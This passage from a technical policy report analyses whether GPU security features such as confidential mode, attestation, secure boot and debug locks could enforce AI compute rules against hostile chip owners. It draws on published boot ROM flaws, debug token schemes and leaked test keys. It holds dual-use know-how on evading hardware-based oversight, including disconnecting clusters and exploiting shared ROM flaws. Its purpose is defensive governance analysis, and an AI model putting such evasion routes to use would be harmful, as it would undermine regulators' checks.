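The third barrier is a firewall around the GPU's registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. A host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing these registers, which on an H100 appear as a 16-megabyte block of addresses. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read all of the block's roughly 4.2 million four-byte fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned values and 80.25% returned errors. With the mode on, 99.78% read zero, 0.19% returned errors and 1,042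 fields (0.02%) still returned values.

This is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything from a host that tries to read it. But the program didn't try to write to any registers, so the scan doesn't show which settings a host could change. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what all of the 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain them. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU System Processor but not most of the accompanying metadata. A hostile host could use the unencrypted metadata to track the commands, and perhaps to repeat, reorder or drop some of them.

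### The owner's place in Nvidia's threat model

Nvidia did consider a hostile owner, since its confidential mode assumes that the host is hostile to the tenant. The attacks Gu and colleagues list include replacing the server's boot firmware, reflashing the GPU, intercepting its traffic and physically removing it. Nvidia also designed the mode to resist what it calls basic physical attacks.

But the owner chooses whether to switch the mode on, and a cloud company makes money when the mode works. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its threat model. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That might deter a cloud company from attacking a GPU to read one customer's data, but an owner with 10,000 GPUs can afford to ruin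 a few while learning how to carry out the attack.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes secure enclaves as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the cloud, these are the cloud company, the chip maker and the customer, respectively. An AI laboratory that trains its own models on its own GPUs both runs the chip and controls the data. It also controls the driver at the other end of the encrypted link and holds the keys that the driver shares with the GPU. Confidential mode would keep the laboratory's host out of the laboratory's own virtual machine, which does not help a regulator.

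Confidential computing could make a regulator's job harder. In full confidential mode, the GPU turns off its performance counters and gives the server's management controller only basic information about the card's health, so a regulator could learn less from these readings about the size of a training run. The regulator could ask to run its own monitoring software inside the protected virtual machine, but Nvidia's current modes assign each GPU to a single virtual machine, so the software would have to share that virtual machine with the laboratory's training program.

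Confidential computing mode also slows some work down. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they assumed the mode was secure. Running a finished model was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but training across all eight GPUs was 10–13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other. A cloud company can pass the added cost on to customers who want the protection. A laboratory training its own model would lose about a tenth of its speed for little benefit, so it would probably leave the mode off unless a rule required it.

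### Protecting a customer and protecting a rule

The same features have to do a different job for a regulator:

| | Protecting a customer | Protecting a regulator's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who opts in | The owner, because customers pay for it | The regulator imposes it, and the owner may want it to fail |
| Who holds the chip | A cloud company, for years, with its reputation at stake | The possible cheat, for years, with time to use a laboratory |
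| What refusal costs the owner | A sale | Nothing, unless the regulator adds a penalty |
| What one extracted key is worth | Possibly the data of many customers | Usually one GPU's place on a register |

Consent is central to Nvidia's position. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber objects on Nvidia's behalf to controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Confidential mode meets that standard because both the cloud company and the customer know about it and want it. A buyer who accepts an export condition in a contract has arguably consented too, though under some pressure, whereas someone who buys from a smuggler has not.

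The two uses differ most when a request for an attestation report goes unanswered. If a bank requests a report from a rented GPU and gets no reply, it doesn't upload its data. The bank loses some time, but its secrets are safe. No software can stop the owner from cutting a tenant's network connection or unplugging the GPU, so Nvidia reasonably leaves denial of service out of scope.

If a regulator requests a report from a laboratory's GPU and gets no reply, the laboratory may have disconnected its cluster from the internet and continued training. Disconnecting does not slow the GPUs, and the regulator, unlike a customer, has no data to withhold in response. Confidential mode has no defence against this denial of service, which lets the laboratory evade the regulator.

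A stolen key is usually less of a threat to a regulator than to a cloud customer. A customer such as a bank generally doesn't care which H100 it gets, so a dishonest cloud company with one GPU's key could use it to deceive one customer after another. If a regulator checks reports against a list of serial numbers, one stolen key can hide the loss of only one GPU. A regulator that skipped this check and accepted a report from any genuine GPU would be as exposed as the bank.

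### Attacks on processor enclaves in 2025

Researchers showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server could extract cryptographic keys, in some cases including secret attestation keys, from Intel's and AMD's systems for protected virtual machines. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their finding that attackers can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that the industry has moved these protections from PCs to server processors that run whole confidential virtual machines. An H100 in confidential mode depends on such a virtual machine.

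Neither AMD nor Intel treated the result as a flaw it had to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for its confidential virtual machines. Intel had already called such attacks out of scope in response to two related ones, Wiretap and Battering RAM, and says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

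Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to prevent leaks from the server's memory as well as from the link to the GPU. But Nvidia relies on the processor makers to protect that memory, and they exclude this kind of attack from their threat models. A tenant who reads only Nvidia's white paper could easily overestimate the protection.

The stolen keys belonged to processors, so the result doesn't show that anyone can copy a GPU's identity. A regulator can still count GPUs, but loses assurance about the software using them. Gu and colleagues explain that the protected virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. If the owner is hostile, a regulator could no longer trust the processor's attestation of the driver or of monitoring software in the virtual machine.

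*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that people confuse confidential execution, attestation, and custody of the machine. A bank that rents from a well-known cloud company gets some assurance about custody from the company's guards, staff checks and reputation. A regulator dealing with a hostile owner has no such assurance, and an attestation report can't provide it.

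### What an attack costs per chip

An attack can be possible without being worthwhile. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that stealing sensitive data might require breaking only one device, whereas getting around a licensing rule might require altering thousands or millions of accelerators. The cost of altering that many chips depends on the equipment, the time and money each chip takes, and how often the attack succeeds.

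Suppose an owner spends a fixed amount *F* developing an attack and then *c* on each chip. If the owner attacks *N* chips, the average cost is *F*/*N* + *c*. With invented figures of $5 million for *F* and $200 for *c*, the cost falls quickly:

| Chips attacked | Share of fixed cost | Work on each chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $200 | $5,000,200 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $200 | $50,200 |
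| 1,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $5,200 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $200 | $250 |

If an attack costs $7 million in total and evading the rule is worth $5,000 per chip, an owner with 1,000 chips would lose $2 million, but an owner with 10,000 would gain $43 million. So a published demonstration that cost millions gives a regulator little reassurance, because a large owner can spread that cost over many chips.

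This assumes that every attempt succeeds. Suppose one attempt in five destroys a GPU worth $30,000. To end up with 10,000 altered GPUs, the owner has to attack 12,500 and lose 2,500. For each success, the lost GPUs add $7,500 and the work on them adds $50, raising the total cost from $700 to $8,250. The attack is then no longer worthwhile for a gain of $5,000 per chip. The risk of damaging the silicon, which Gu and colleagues mention only in passing, could matter more than the price of the equipment.

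An owner who extracts identity keys has to attack each GPU separately, because each has its own key. But every H100 has the same boot ROM, and many run the same firmware. If an owner finds a flaw in this shared code that can be exploited through software, breaking each additional chip costs almost nothing, and the owner need not lose any GPUs. The $5 million then comes to $500 per chip over 10,000 chips, or $5 over a million. The owner could also sell or publish the method, and other owners would not have to pay for the research again.

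Giving each chip its own key is a good defence only if no shared flaw exposes all the keys. A regulator should know the cost of the cheapest attack across the whole model line, which may be far lower than that of opening one chip in a laboratory.

### Owners who hide and owners who don't

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The difference between the last two matters because, as Petrie and Aarne explain, a covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to escape detection, while an open one is prepared to break the rule in public.

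A company under domestic regulation would normally act in secret, and it would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees because any of them might report it. Petrie and Aarne note that this risk doesn't always stop companies, since dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that was secretly violating a treaty could involve hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty could assign thousands. A state might also have helped design the chips, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness.

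Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough if the aim is to verify what an owner has done. To enforce a rule on future use, they want the chip to disable itself permanently when someone tampers with it, because an overt adversary doesn't care about leaving evidence.

### How a regulator can respond

Petrie and Aarne's standard is that cheating should cost most owners more than they gain from it in most circumstances. A chip doesn't have to be perfectly secure to meet this standard, and a regulator can change both the cost of cheating and the likely gain.

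**Hardening** makes attacks more expensive, but large owners can spread a fixed cost over many chips. If a better design raised the fixed cost in the example from $5 million to $50 million, an owner with 100,000 chips would still pay only $700 per chip. Making each chip slower to attack, or more likely to break during the attack, would be more effective against large owners. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of today's AI chips, and export licences that are easier to get for better-protected chips. However, physical hardening mostly helps with chips that haven't been made yet. Hardening the GPU also wouldn't protect the server's processor, and neither AMD nor Intel promised to do so in its reply.

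Inspection works best against large-scale cheating. Suppose an owner has tampered with 500 of its 10,000 GPUs, the tampering leaves visible evidence, and an inspector picks 60 at random. The chance of missing all the altered ones is about 0.95^60, or 5%. If the owner has altered only ten GPUs, the inspector has a 94% chance of finding none of them. That may be acceptable for a rule about total computing power, because ten GPUs add little to the total, but not if one GPU could expose a valuable secret. Inspection also depends on the owner producing the GPUs the inspector picks. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating owner to report a small number of altered devices as lost or unavailable, but it would struggle to explain the loss of 500.

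Revoking a stolen key removes most of its value to a dishonest cloud company, but someone must first discover the theft. The regulator can then strike the key from its register and ask the owner to explain what happened to the GPU, though the GPU will keep computing. If an attack exposes the keys of a whole model line, Nvidia would have to revoke the certificates of honest owners too, which would do more harm than good unless replacements were ready.

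The regulator can **treat refusal as a signal** by setting a deadline for GPUs to respond and investigating any that miss it, though some will miss it for innocent reasons. Suppose that, after the regulator has accounted for broken boards, an owner still has 10,000 GPUs on the register and has illegally moved 100 of them. In the first week, those 100 don't respond, and neither do 300 others that are in repair or on servers that are down, so only a quarter of the unresponsive GPUs have been moved. A month later, all but 30 of the 300 are working again. The moved GPUs are now 100 of the remaining 130, or 77%, which is high enough to justify sending an inspector.

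An owner's silence is stronger evidence of cheating when honest owners report reliably, so the regulator should make reporting easy. It also needs the authority to act when an owner stops. A sales contract could require the buyer to report through a service such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, and the regulator could refuse further exports to an owner who stopped reporting. This gives an owner who is cheating secretly a reason to keep reporting, but it has little effect on a smuggler's customer or a state that has left the treaty.

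For those owners, the regulator needs something that acts on the chip itself. CNAS suggests operating licences for when a chip's user refuses a legally required check. If the regulator renews a licence only after it receives a valid report, an owner who stays silent eventually loses the use of the GPU. But the licence check runs on hardware that the owner holds, and it gives the owner a much stronger reason to attack that hardware. An owner who could previously ignore the regulator without consequence now has to break the chip to keep using it, and can afford to spend up to the value of the whole cluster doing so.

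## Flaws in boot code that cannot be changed

The cheapest way for an owner to break many chips is a flaw in code they all share, and the boot ROM is the worst place for one, since nobody can correct it after manufacture. Makers accept this because of a dilemma:

1. Some code has to run first, and no earlier code can check it.
2. If the owner can change that code, the owner can remove its signature check.
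3. If nobody can change it, nobody can fix its errors.
4. Any program that loads and checks firmware may contain errors.

So either the owner can alter the first code, or the chip is stuck with whatever mistakes its designers made.

Makers usually choose fixed code for the first stage of boot because an owner can certainly alter unprotected code, whereas a fixed ROM fails only if it contains a serious error and somebody finds it. Letting only the maker change this code would require a mechanism to confirm that a change came from the maker, and that mechanism would itself have to be right from the start.

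Flaws in replaceable boot code are much easier to deal with. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes old start-up programs for PCs that carry Microsoft's signature but let an attacker get around secure boot. Once these programs are added to a list of forbidden signatures, computers with the updated list will refuse to run them. The code that checks the list can block these programs because it runs before they do, but no code runs before a boot ROM to block it in the same way.

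### Why one flaw defeats every later check

Suppose the boot ROM in an H100's security processor, the FSP, had a flaw that let the owner run a few of their own instructions before the ROM had finished. The owner could use them to skip the signature check on the FSP's firmware and load an altered copy. That copy would start an altered version of the first mutable code, which would start a resource manager with no licence check. Later signature checks wouldn't stop this, because the owner would have replaced the code that performs them. A longer signing key wouldn't help either, because the owner never needs Nvidia's key.

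A rollback counter wouldn't help either, because it blocks old firmware that contains a known flaw, and here the flaw is in the chip itself. The fused minimum version stays in place, but the owner's code can skip the comparison or give the altered firmware whatever version number it needs. Nvidia could not prevent this by raising the minimum.

Attestation may fail too. On a DICE chip, an owner who controls the boot ROM can use the chip's unique secret, before it is locked, to calculate the keys that genuine firmware would have had, then sign a report containing the genuine firmware's hashes. On an H100, a flaw in the FSP's ROM might not expose the identity key directly if, as Gu and colleagues conclude, only SEC2 can read it. But altered firmware might still get SEC2 to certify false measurements.

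### Three flaws in chips already sold

On 24 April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, a processor for mobile and embedded devices. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports the flaw in some Tegra processors released before 2016. The recovery mode, which accepts software over USB, had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write more data than the memory set aside for it could hold. An attacker with access to the USB port could bypass secure boot and run unverified code, but nobody could do this over the internet.

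OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-6242* lists no fix or workaround from Nvidia, so the makers of finished products had to respond. Cisco (2018), which used the chip in video-conferencing equipment, released software that blocked access to the flaw without changing the ROM. It permanently disabled the recovery mode, even if a customer later went back to an older version. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) listed several of the company's older computer modules as possibly affected and announced no plans to act, noting that the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot. Without an update like Cisco's, devices remained vulnerable to anyone who could plug in a cable, though not to remote attackers. Cisco's remedy also depends on the owner's cooperation, since an owner who wanted to use the flaw would not install the update.

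Nvidia's next chip in the series, the Tegra X2, seems to have a similar problem. In late 2025, Katze reported in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* that every Tegra X2 has an unpatchable flaw in the boot ROM's USB recovery mode.

Apple's flaw affected far more generations of chip. An exploit called checkm8, made public on 27 September 2019, worked on chips from the A5 to the A11, which Apple used in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and other devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explain that an attacker had to connect the device to a computer during startup and put it into a firmware-update mode. They knew of no practical fix and concluded that only replacing the device with one that had a newer chip would guarantee immunity.

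Two things limited the harm to iPhone users. Restarting the phone removed any changes the attacker had made to its software. Data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, also remained inaccessible unless the attacker had the owner's PIN or fingerprint. The first limit would do little to help a regulator, because a GPU's owner can repeat the attack after every restart and may leave the machine running for months in between. The second is more encouraging because it suggests that a separate processor can protect its data even when the main boot ROM fails.

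The A12 and A13 are not vulnerable to checkm8 but have a different permanent flaw, which researchers at Paradigm Shift disclosed in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* attributes it to a hardware fault in the USB controller combined with a configuration error in the ROM. Exploiting it also requires physical access. According to PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected by latest variation of Apple*, Apple fixed the hardware from the A14 onward. Every iPhone chip from the A5 to the A13 is therefore vulnerable to one exploit or the other.

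Intel's case is more relevant to governance because the flaw affected servers and exposed attestation keys. Intel's Converged Security and Management Engine is a controller in the chipset that checks firmware for other components and stores keys. Roughly speaking, the hardware left the engine's memory unprotected for a fraction of a millisecond after each reset. Intel (2019) listed the flaw in an advisory on 14 May 2019, describing an attacker with physical access, and later credited a partner with finding it first. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Positive Technologies, which had found the flaw independently, disclosed in early March 2020 that it was in the boot ROM of most Intel chipsets from the previous five years.

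In a white paper that June, Intel (2020) acknowledged that an attacker might take control of the ROM, load their own firmware and obtain two attestation keys unique to the machine. Intel stressed that Positive Technologies had tested a machine whose manufacturer had never applied the final factory locks. Some protections survived because they relied on other hardware. For example, Intel's SGX enclaves were unaffected except for a clock and counter service on PCs. A boot-measurement feature also remained secure if it used a separate TPM chip.

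Intel corrected the hardware in newer chips. The older ROMs could not be patched, so Intel released firmware that blocked the known routes to the engine's memory. On one chipset family, the firmware blocks other components' access to that memory before the engine resets or enters a low-power state, and restores it once the protection is on. A rollback counter stops an attacker from removing this workaround by restoring old firmware. But only four of the eight chip families in Intel's compatibility table had hardware rollback protection, which also needed support from the computer's manufacturer.

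All three flaws required physical access, which reassures most users. NCC Group's *There's a Hole in Your SoC*, about a boot ROM flaw in a MediaTek chip, notes that the severity of such attacks depends heavily on the product's threat model. In governance, the possible attacker has physical access to the chip from the day it arrives.

### What designers can do, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to make the boot ROM very small. Suppose carefully reviewed code has one exploitable error per 10,000 lines (an invented figure), and that errors occur independently. A ROM of 20,000 lines would then have an 86% chance of containing at least one such error, and a ROM of 2,000 lines an 18% chance. Recovery over USB is an obvious feature to leave out because it appears so often in the cases above. But an owner whose firmware became corrupted might then have to reprogram the flash memory directly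 or replace the board.

Designers can also prove mathematically that the code lacks certain errors. Nvidia does some of this with SPARK, a programming language whose tools can check a program against a written specification. According to AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, Nvidia began with a three-month trial in late 2018, converting nearly all the code in two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs served as a root of trust for other security processors. Nvidia's teams now use SPARK for boot ROM firmware, among other things. The proofs show that the code has no run-time errors such as buffer overflows and, in some cases, that it does what its specification requires.

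A proof of this kind, if it covered the relevant code, should have ruled out the Tegra X1's buffer overflow. It would probably not have caught Intel's flaw, because the ROM could have followed its specification while the hardware left its memory exposed. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) describes an example of this limit at Nvidia, where researchers set out to attack firmware written in SPARK and ended up attacking the specification of the processor it ran on. Binarly's *Glitching RISC-V Chips* explains that an ambiguity in that specification could make fault injection possible. Fault injection is a physical attack, so it matters if the chip's owner is hostile.

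The extra work seems manageable for small programs. One Nvidia manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C but found the effect on schedules to be "a minor annoyance" when his team chose small, isolated components. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it is unlikely to dwell on failures in its case study. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Nvidia's engineers describe proving selected modules and testing what they can't prove, such as the results of calls to code in other languages.

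Another option is to reserve some eFuses for patches to the ROM. Each patch contains an address in the ROM and a replacement instruction. When the processor reaches that address, a circuit supplies the replacement instead. If an address takes 16 bits and an instruction 32, ten patches need 480 fuses plus a few for error checking. Ten patches may be enough to correct a missing length check but not to rewrite a USB driver.

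Anyone who can patch the boot code can also remove its signature check. The maker can blow a final fuse at the factory to prevent further patches, but then it can fix only chips that are still there. If the maker leaves patching open so that it can fix chips already sold, the chip must check that each patch is genuine, and a flaw in that check could be permanent. The owner must also let the chip install the patch.

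An external second checker, such as the microcontroller Nvidia added to Ampere systems, could stop malformed firmware before it reaches a flaw in the GPU's own boot ROM. The controller has a boot ROM too, which may have flaws, but two independently designed ROMs are unlikely to have the same one. However, an owner can remove or replace the controller, or exploit a GPU flaw that can be reached without going through the firmware it checks. The controller therefore protects a tenant from malware better than it protects a regulator from the owner. It also requires an extra component on every board.

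Keys that change with the firmware help a maker recover from flaws in later code. Intel's management engine derives one such key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's security version number. After fixing a flaw that exposed attestation keys, Intel raises the version number, and its server sends a new attestation key only to firmware that has the matching derived key. Old firmware can't calculate that key. But the ROM performs the derivation, so an attacker who controls the ROM could calculate the key for any version. Intel acknowledges that this recovery is not secure if the ROM is compromised. Even when recovery works, the maker has to issue new keys for every affected chip and keep a server running to deliver them.

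### What is known about the Hopper and Blackwell boot ROMs

There appears to be no published analysis of the boot ROM in Hopper, Blackwell or any later Nvidia GPU, no public advisory about a flaw in one, and no published proof that one is correct. Nertney writes that immutability and formal verification provide the foundation for a root of trust, but doesn't specify which of the H100's code Nvidia verified or what it proved about that code. AdaCore mentions boot ROM firmware but doesn't name a GPU generation. Together, these sources make it plausible that Nvidia verified at least part of the FSP's ROM, but they are much weaker evidence than a proof that outsiders could check.

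The lack of reported flaws is only modest evidence that the ROM is sound. The iPhone 4S went on sale in 2011, so checkm8 took about eight years to become public even though millions of people owned the phones and many wanted to unlock them. The H100 has been on sale only since 2022, costs tens of thousands of dollars, and has attracted far fewer hobbyists.

Nvidia could give regulators better evidence by letting the regulators' experts inspect the ROM's source code and any proofs. Because the ROM never changes, one thorough review would apply to every chip with the same version. The experts would also need to confirm that the chips contain the code they reviewed, perhaps by examining a few chips chosen at random.

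### A flaw found in year two

Suppose a maker sells GPUs at a steady rate of 100,000 a year for three years, and each stays in use for six years. A regulator relies on secure boot to enforce licences on all of them. At the end of year two, somebody publishes a boot ROM flaw that lets owners remove the licence check.

By then, 200,000 vulnerable GPUs are in use, with five years of life left on average. How many more join them depends on how quickly the maker can produce a corrected chip:

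| Maker's response | Vulnerable GPUs in total | GPU-years of use after discovery | Time until the last one retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops selling the flawed chip at once | 200,000 | 1.0 million | 6 years |
| Switches to a corrected chip after six months | 250,000 | 1.3 million | 6.5 years |
| Sells the flawed chip until the end of year three | 300,000 | 1.6 million | 7 years |

Over their lifetimes, the 300,000 GPUs would provide 1.8 million GPU-years. If the maker changes nothing, 89% of that comes after the flaw is public. Even an immediate halt to sales leaves a million GPU-years exposed, because most of the exposed GPU-years come from chips that customers already have.

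Replacing the first 200,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $6 billion. An honest owner has little reason to pay for this, since the flaw doesn't slow the GPUs, and a dishonest one would rather keep them. The regulator could stop counting the vulnerable GPUs' reports as evidence of which firmware they run, and inspect the buildings where they are kept. Their share of the world's computing power would also shrink as faster chips came into use, though that would mean a long wait of six or seven years.

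These figures count from the flaw's publication, but an owner might find it earlier and not disclose it. If an owner found it at the end of year one, the regulator would spend another year accepting reports and renewing licences for GPUs that no longer enforced those licences.

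## Debug ports, test modes and service unlocks

An owner doesn't need to find a flaw in the boot ROM if the maker has built a way around the ROM. Most complex chips have such a bypass for at least part of their lives, because the maker's engineers need to see and control things that a finished product should hide. A regulator has to know when that access ends and who can restore it.

### Why makers need privileged access

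Manufacturers need test access to a chip before it is packaged, because some dies on every wafer are defective and starting firmware on each one would be a slow way to find them. Designers therefore link the chip's internal storage cells into long chains. In scan testing, a test machine pushes a known pattern into a chain, runs the circuit briefly and reads the result back out. Anyone who controls this process can read much of what the chip holds at that moment, possibly including keys.

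Firmware developers need to pause a processor, look at its memory and run it one instruction at a time. They usually do this through JTAG, a standard debugging connection named after the Joint Test Action Group. Someone with full JTAG control of a security processor can make it accept code that fails a signature check.

Makers also want to examine chips that fail in use. If a GPU fails after 18 months, Nvidia will want to know whether thousands of others have the same defect. But the failed GPU may still contain its identity key and some of the customer's data. *Debug Unlock*, a guide from the microcontroller maker Silicon Labs, recommends one unlocking method for failure analysis because it preserves the contents of the chip's memory. A regulator would rather have the maker erase the key and data before unlocking the chip.

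### OpenTitan's life-cycle states

Chips usually control this access through life-cycle states. Nvidia's white papers don't list the states of its GPUs, but OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes those of the open-source root-of-trust chip in full:

| State | Use | Scan tests and direct access to stored data | Debug port | Runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | New die | No | No | No |
| Test locked | Transport between factories | No | No | No |
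| Test unlocked | Factory testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Development | Writing firmware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Production | Normal use | No | No | Yes |
| Production end | Normal use, with no possible return | No | No | Yes |
| Return | Diagnosing failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrap | Disposal | No | No | No |

The chip records these states in one-time-programmable memory, so it can't go back to an earlier one. If a fault or an attack leaves an invalid value in that memory, the chip behaves as if it had been scrapped.

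Hardware prevents the factory from loading certain root secrets while the chip is test-unlocked. The maker must therefore lock the test functions before giving the chip an identity, so a worker with scan access finds no identity key to copy. If a factory instead injected keys through the test contacts, the key would be on the chip while test access was still open.

OpenTitan's designers considered but rejected letting engineers temporarily unlock debugging on a production chip. The unlock would have had to expire after a set time and number of restarts, and the chip would have had to check a signed reply to a fresh random number. Even then, an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. To debug a production chip, the maker has to move it permanently to the return state.

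### Shared secrets and per-device tokens

Some of these moves require an unlock token, which in OpenTitan is a secret value that the chip checks. The token for leaving the raw state is built into the chip's logic and is the same on every OpenTitan chip. This is tolerable because a raw chip has no secrets, so a thief who learned the token could do little more than test blank dies.

Each chip has its own token for entering the return state, and the maker holds it. A technician who learns the token while repairing one GPU therefore can't use it to unlock others of the same model. The maker still has to store all the tokens or calculate them from a master key, and anyone who copied the token database or the master key could unlock every chip.

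A token can also be a signed permission instead of a password. Nvidia's *mlxtokengenerator*, a manual for tokens on its network hardware, describes how a tool generates a request, a dedicated server signs it and the device installs the result. Some of these tokens answer a challenge from the device, which should prevent reuse. But the tool can prepare requests for every eligible device it finds on a machine in one batch. If the server signs a thousand requests as easily as one, device-specific tokens do little to limit mass unlocking.

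Tokens can grant different amounts of access. According to Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update*, which covers the company's network adapters, a "CS" token, also called a customer token, lets software write to hardware registers that are otherwise read-only, but not directly to the flash memory that holds the firmware. A regulator would need to know the limits of each kind of token, since a token meant for reading error logs could be harmless while one that starts special debug firmware might not be.

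A per-device token doesn't have to be a one-time token, either. In Silicon Labs' scheme, a company that receives a chip's access certificate can use it to create as many unlock tokens as it likes, and let third parties debug the chip, without going back to the customer who issued the certificate.

### Erasing secrets before a return

The return state opens everything, so a chip that enters it with its secrets intact exposes them to whoever does the repair. OpenTitan has two defences. Before the chip can enter the return state, hardware erases all the owner's data in flash and confirms that it has gone. The chip also uses its life-cycle state as an input when it derives keys. In simplified form:

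*K*(production) = KDF(*U*, "production")

*K*(return) = KDF(*U*, "return")

A chip in the return state therefore can't generate its production keys. OpenTitan includes this step so that the maker can't use its return token to impersonate the chip's owner. The protection depends on the test functions being unable to access *U*, since anyone who read *U* could calculate both keys.

This would make repairs visible to a regulator. A returned GPU could no longer sign with its registered key, so it would drop off the register and the owner would have to explain where it went. If an owner bribed a repair contractor to unlock a GPU and send it back, the GPU would fail its next identity check.

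An H100 may not work this way, because its identity key is in fuses and a change of state wouldn't automatically change the key. Nvidia would have to block access to those fuses or destroy their contents before opening the chip, and its white papers don't state whether it does. Erasure is possible even in permanent memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for example, allows for fuse areas that the maker can clear when it decommissions a device.

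Nvidia's *Operational Security Requirements*, for server trays with its Grace processors, instructs operators to remove a debug token after use and then reset the storage of the management controllers and the processor. This should clear anything the debugging session left behind, but it relies on the operator to act after the session. An honest cloud company has every reason to follow the instruction, while an owner who used the session to change something would skip it.

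### Debug access in and out of confidential mode

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable JTAG in confidential mode. In this mode, the server's management controller also cannot access the tenant's data and can read only basic health information.

The mode also has a developer-tools version that keeps the encryption on but reopens the GPU's performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow. The counters measure activity and don't reveal keys, so this exposes much less than JTAG does, but someone who watched them could infer things about a tenant's work. A bank should refuse a GPU in this version, while a regulator trying to estimate the size of a training run might prefer it.

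Most governance uses can't depend on either version of confidential mode being on, because the owner chooses the setting. Nertney defines the "off" setting as standard operation, with none of the confidential mode's special firewalls active. The identity key and the firmware check therefore have to be secure whether the mode is on or off.

Nvidia's statement about JTAG could mean that fuses permanently lock the dangerous functions on every GPU sold, and that confidential mode only disables harmless ones. It could also mean that JTAG gives deeper access in ordinary mode, perhaps with a token. The first seems more likely, because Nvidia claims that its GPUs always run only authenticated firmware, which would be false if any owner could change the firmware through a debug port. But this is an inference from marketing and technical summaries, so a regulator shouldn't base a treaty on it.

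Two vulnerability reports from September 2025 indicate that debug access on some Nvidia systems depended partly on settings that Nvidia could get wrong after the hardware was finished. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes a misconfiguration of the LS10, a switch chip in Nvidia's HGX and DGX servers, that could let an attacker set an "unsafe debug access level". *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes the same problem in the VBIOS of Hopper systems up to version 1.7.1. Both reports mention only denial of service as a possible result, so they are not evidence that anyone could extract keys or load altered firmware. Version 1.7.1 is also the newest release that Nvidia's rollback note for confidential-computing users rules out, and the two may be related.

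A verifier could avoid some of this guesswork if the GPU's signed report included its debug state. CHIPS Alliance requires this of a root of trust because it considers enabling debug access a configuration change that the chip should measure and attest. Nvidia provides a command on its BlueField network processors that displays the life-cycle state "GA Secured" when secure boot is on. But owners could fake a command's output on their own computers, so the GPU would have to include the state in the measurements it signs. Nvidia doesn't say in its white papers whether any of the H100's 64 records contains it.

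### Test keys in finished products

Every lock on a chip can work and still be useless if the manufacturer ships the chip with the wrong key, as happened with PCs on a large scale.

Secure boot on a PC depends on a Platform Key, whose holder can change the lists of software the machine accepts or rejects. American Megatrends (AMI), a company that supplies firmware to PC makers, gave its customers test versions of this key, apparently expecting each customer to replace them. The certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", but many manufacturers shipped PCs with the test keys anyway. Binarly, a firmware security company, disclosed the problem on 24 July 2024 and called it PKfail.

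For its *PKfail* report, Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images and found test keys in more than 10% of them, including one from May 2012 and one from June 2024. The report lists almost 900 affected devices. The images contained 22 different keys, which unrelated manufacturers shared. One private key had leaked through a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who had that key could bypass secure boot on every device that relied on it. Dell automatically replaced the test keys in some of its product lines, but its XPS 8960 desktop still shipped with one.

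*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) covers 10,095 firmware images uploaded to Binarly's free scanner. Of these, 791 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. Pagani gives 8.5%, which comes from dividing by the safe images alone. People chose what to upload, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all PCs. The leaked key was the most common, appearing in 230 images. The scanner also found test keys in firmware from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

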